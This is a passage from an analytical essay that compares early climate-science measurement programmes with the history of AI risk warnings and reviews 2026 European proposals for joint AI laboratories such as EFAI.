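Governments have heard the warning but do not agree on what to do. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and that it should share good practice rather than set up a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the opposite view and promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council …*.

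### Trends, models, forecasts and ministries

Whether a network would have brought the warning to governments much earlier depends on what other obstacles there were. Michie noted one in 1973, when he wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, so he could only collect opinions. Charles David Keeling, by contrast, had four years of readings from Mauna Loa by 1962.

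Computer scientists did have some measurements that rose over time. From the late 1960s, chess programs had ratings on the same scale as human players, and the best programs improved until one beat the world champion in 1997. Officials had no reason to find this alarming, because a chess program could only play chess.

Modellers could calculate a rise in temperature from the carbon dioxide curve, but nobody could calculate the chance of losing control of a machine from a chess rating. In 2009 members of the AAAI panel were still asking for a proper definition of the intelligence explosion that Good had described in 1965. The lack of an agreed model was probably a greater obstacle than the lack of a trend, because researchers could not use a trend as a warning without explaining where it led.

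Failed forecasts seem less important. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and a minister who remembered this in 1985 might well have ignored the next prediction. But many researchers were more cautious. Michie's respondents, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarises them, were roughly divided between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost three-quarters of their predictions had still not proved wrong. (The fifty-year predictions fell due in 2022, and those at least were too early.)

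The distance of the predicted danger does not explain why officials were indifferent to warnings about machines either. The Stockholm study warned of dangerous climate change within a hundred years, and governments responded by asking GARP to investigate. An official who read Michie's poll would have learned that many experts expected the possible danger from machines sooner than that, but that the experts did not agree it was real.

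No government service was responsible for artificial intelligence. Directors of weather services employed people who understood climate science, and they could expect more work and money from a climate programme. The offices that funded artificial intelligence, such as DARPA and the Japanese trade ministry, wanted more capable machines and had little reason to look for dangers in them. The lack of a responsible service was a handicap, but governments can create one quickly when they want to. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, after ministers had become concerned.

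### What a programme might have measured

Computer scientists' lack of measurements and concern may plausibly have resulted from the lack of a programme. In 1955 climate scientists had neither a reliable carbon dioxide trend nor a model that could turn one into a temperature, and their concern grew as they acquired both. With a programme of their own, computer scientists might also have found something to measure and then become worried.

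Michie's £4,000 was worth about $10,000 at the time, roughly what Roger Revelle found for Keeling when the money ran out in 1958. The similar sums make the reply more attractive, but Keeling spent his money on measuring the air, while Michie planned to consult experts. A two-year study might have given governments a better collection of opinions, but it would have done little to settle the disagreement between people who called the risk negligible and people who called it substantial.

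It is also unclear what Michie could have measured instead. Carbon dioxide readings from 1958 and today can be plotted on one curve because they measure the same gas. The leading AI programs of the 1970s, however, worked mostly with symbols and rules that people had written, and researchers later largely abandoned these for neural networks, which learn from examples. Powell notes that the harms her group had predicted came about through methods it had not considered. A careful record of rule-based programs between 1970 and 2000 would have shown slow progress, which might reasonably have reassured an official.

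When progress did speed up, researchers had a test that recorded it. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network cut the error rate in recognising objects from about 26 per cent to about 15. Selman dates the change of mood to the next year or two and attributes it mainly to machine perception. So the reply is right that measurement can create concern. But an annual contest run by university researchers provided enough measurement, and they could hardly have recorded the improvement before someone had built the network that achieved it.

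GARP's ships and balloons observed the atmosphere without noticeably changing it, but artificial intelligence researchers with that kind of money would have spent most of it on building better machines, as DARPA's researchers did. That might have made the danger arrive sooner, along with the evidence of it. The researchers might also have reached governments a few years earlier, perhaps with better tests and people whom officials trusted, though several decades earlier seems unlikely.

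### Proposals for a joint laboratory

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission to pool their research. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs more computing than universities have. Founding companies, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed an initial €800 million over five years. The states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night.

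According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the companies' contribution includes money, computing time and engineering help. The states will form a consortium that will hold the public computing capacity and be the laboratory's shareholder. The laboratory will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. In January 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that a "European Frontier AI initiative" would begin in late March. This was apparently the same project under an earlier name, so its start has already been delayed.

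Two other European plans are less advanced or narrower in scope. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy*, the Centre complains that Europe lacks trustworthy AI of its own. The European Commission has put €107 million into RAISE, a pilot that supports the use of AI in scientific research, according to its *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*.

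None of the three exists mainly to measure the dangers of AI, but that need not disqualify them, because the IGY and GARP were not set up to warn anyone either. Two proposals involving bodies other than laboratories would do more to supply shared measurements. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a common framework for testing the most advanced models, which the UN's scientific panel would help to develop. The 21 countries want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and have suggested a new international body to set standards and check whether countries comply.

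| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in December 2026 | Shared data | Shared models | People | Official channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Seven states, the Commission and companies | Launched, not yet operating | Planned | Possible, but licences undecided | Yes | Yes, through the states' consortium |
| "CERN for AI" | Centre for Future Generations | Proposal | Possible | Likely | Yes | Yes, if states join |
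| RAISE | European Commission | Pilot | For scientific research | Tools for science | Yes | Yes, through coordination with EU members |
| Common testing framework | NYU Center on International Cooperation | Proposal | Yes, test results | No | Some | Yes, through the Global Dialogue |
| New international body | 21 countries and the Commission | Call to UN members | Yes, incident reports | No | Some | Yes |

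The official channels would be narrower than GARP's. The Soviet Union and the United States both took part in GARP, while neither China nor the United States is among EFAI's founders, and neither signed the September statement. Fear of depending on other countries did much to bring about EFAI, as it had ESPRIT. EFAI's founders want it to practise open science and produce new companies, and they have not yet decided on what terms it will publish its models. Those terms will determine whether a laboratory in Beijing or California can test EFAI's work in its own model, as James Hansen's group could test Manabe's rule for storms.
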